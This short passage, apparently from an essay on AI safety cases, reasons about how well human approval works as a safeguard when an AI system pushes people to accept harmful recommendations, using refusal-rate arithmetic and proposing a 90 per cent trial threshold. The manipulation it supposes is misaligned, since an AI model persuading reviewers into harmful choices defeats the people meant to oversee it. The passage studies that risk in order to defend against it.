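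A safety case that relied on human approval would need an estimate of how often people refuse harmful recommendations when the system is trying to get them accepted. Suppose reviewers refuse 95 per cent of them. If the system made a thousand in a year, fifty would get through. If a more persuasive model cut the refusal rate to 80 per cent, two hundred would get through, and the harm would be four times as great even though the reviewers had the same formal powers. The developer could commit in advance to stop counting human approval as a safeguard if refusals in realistic trials fell below, say, 90 per cent. Those trials would have to include the model's track record and its choice of options to present, as well as its arguments.
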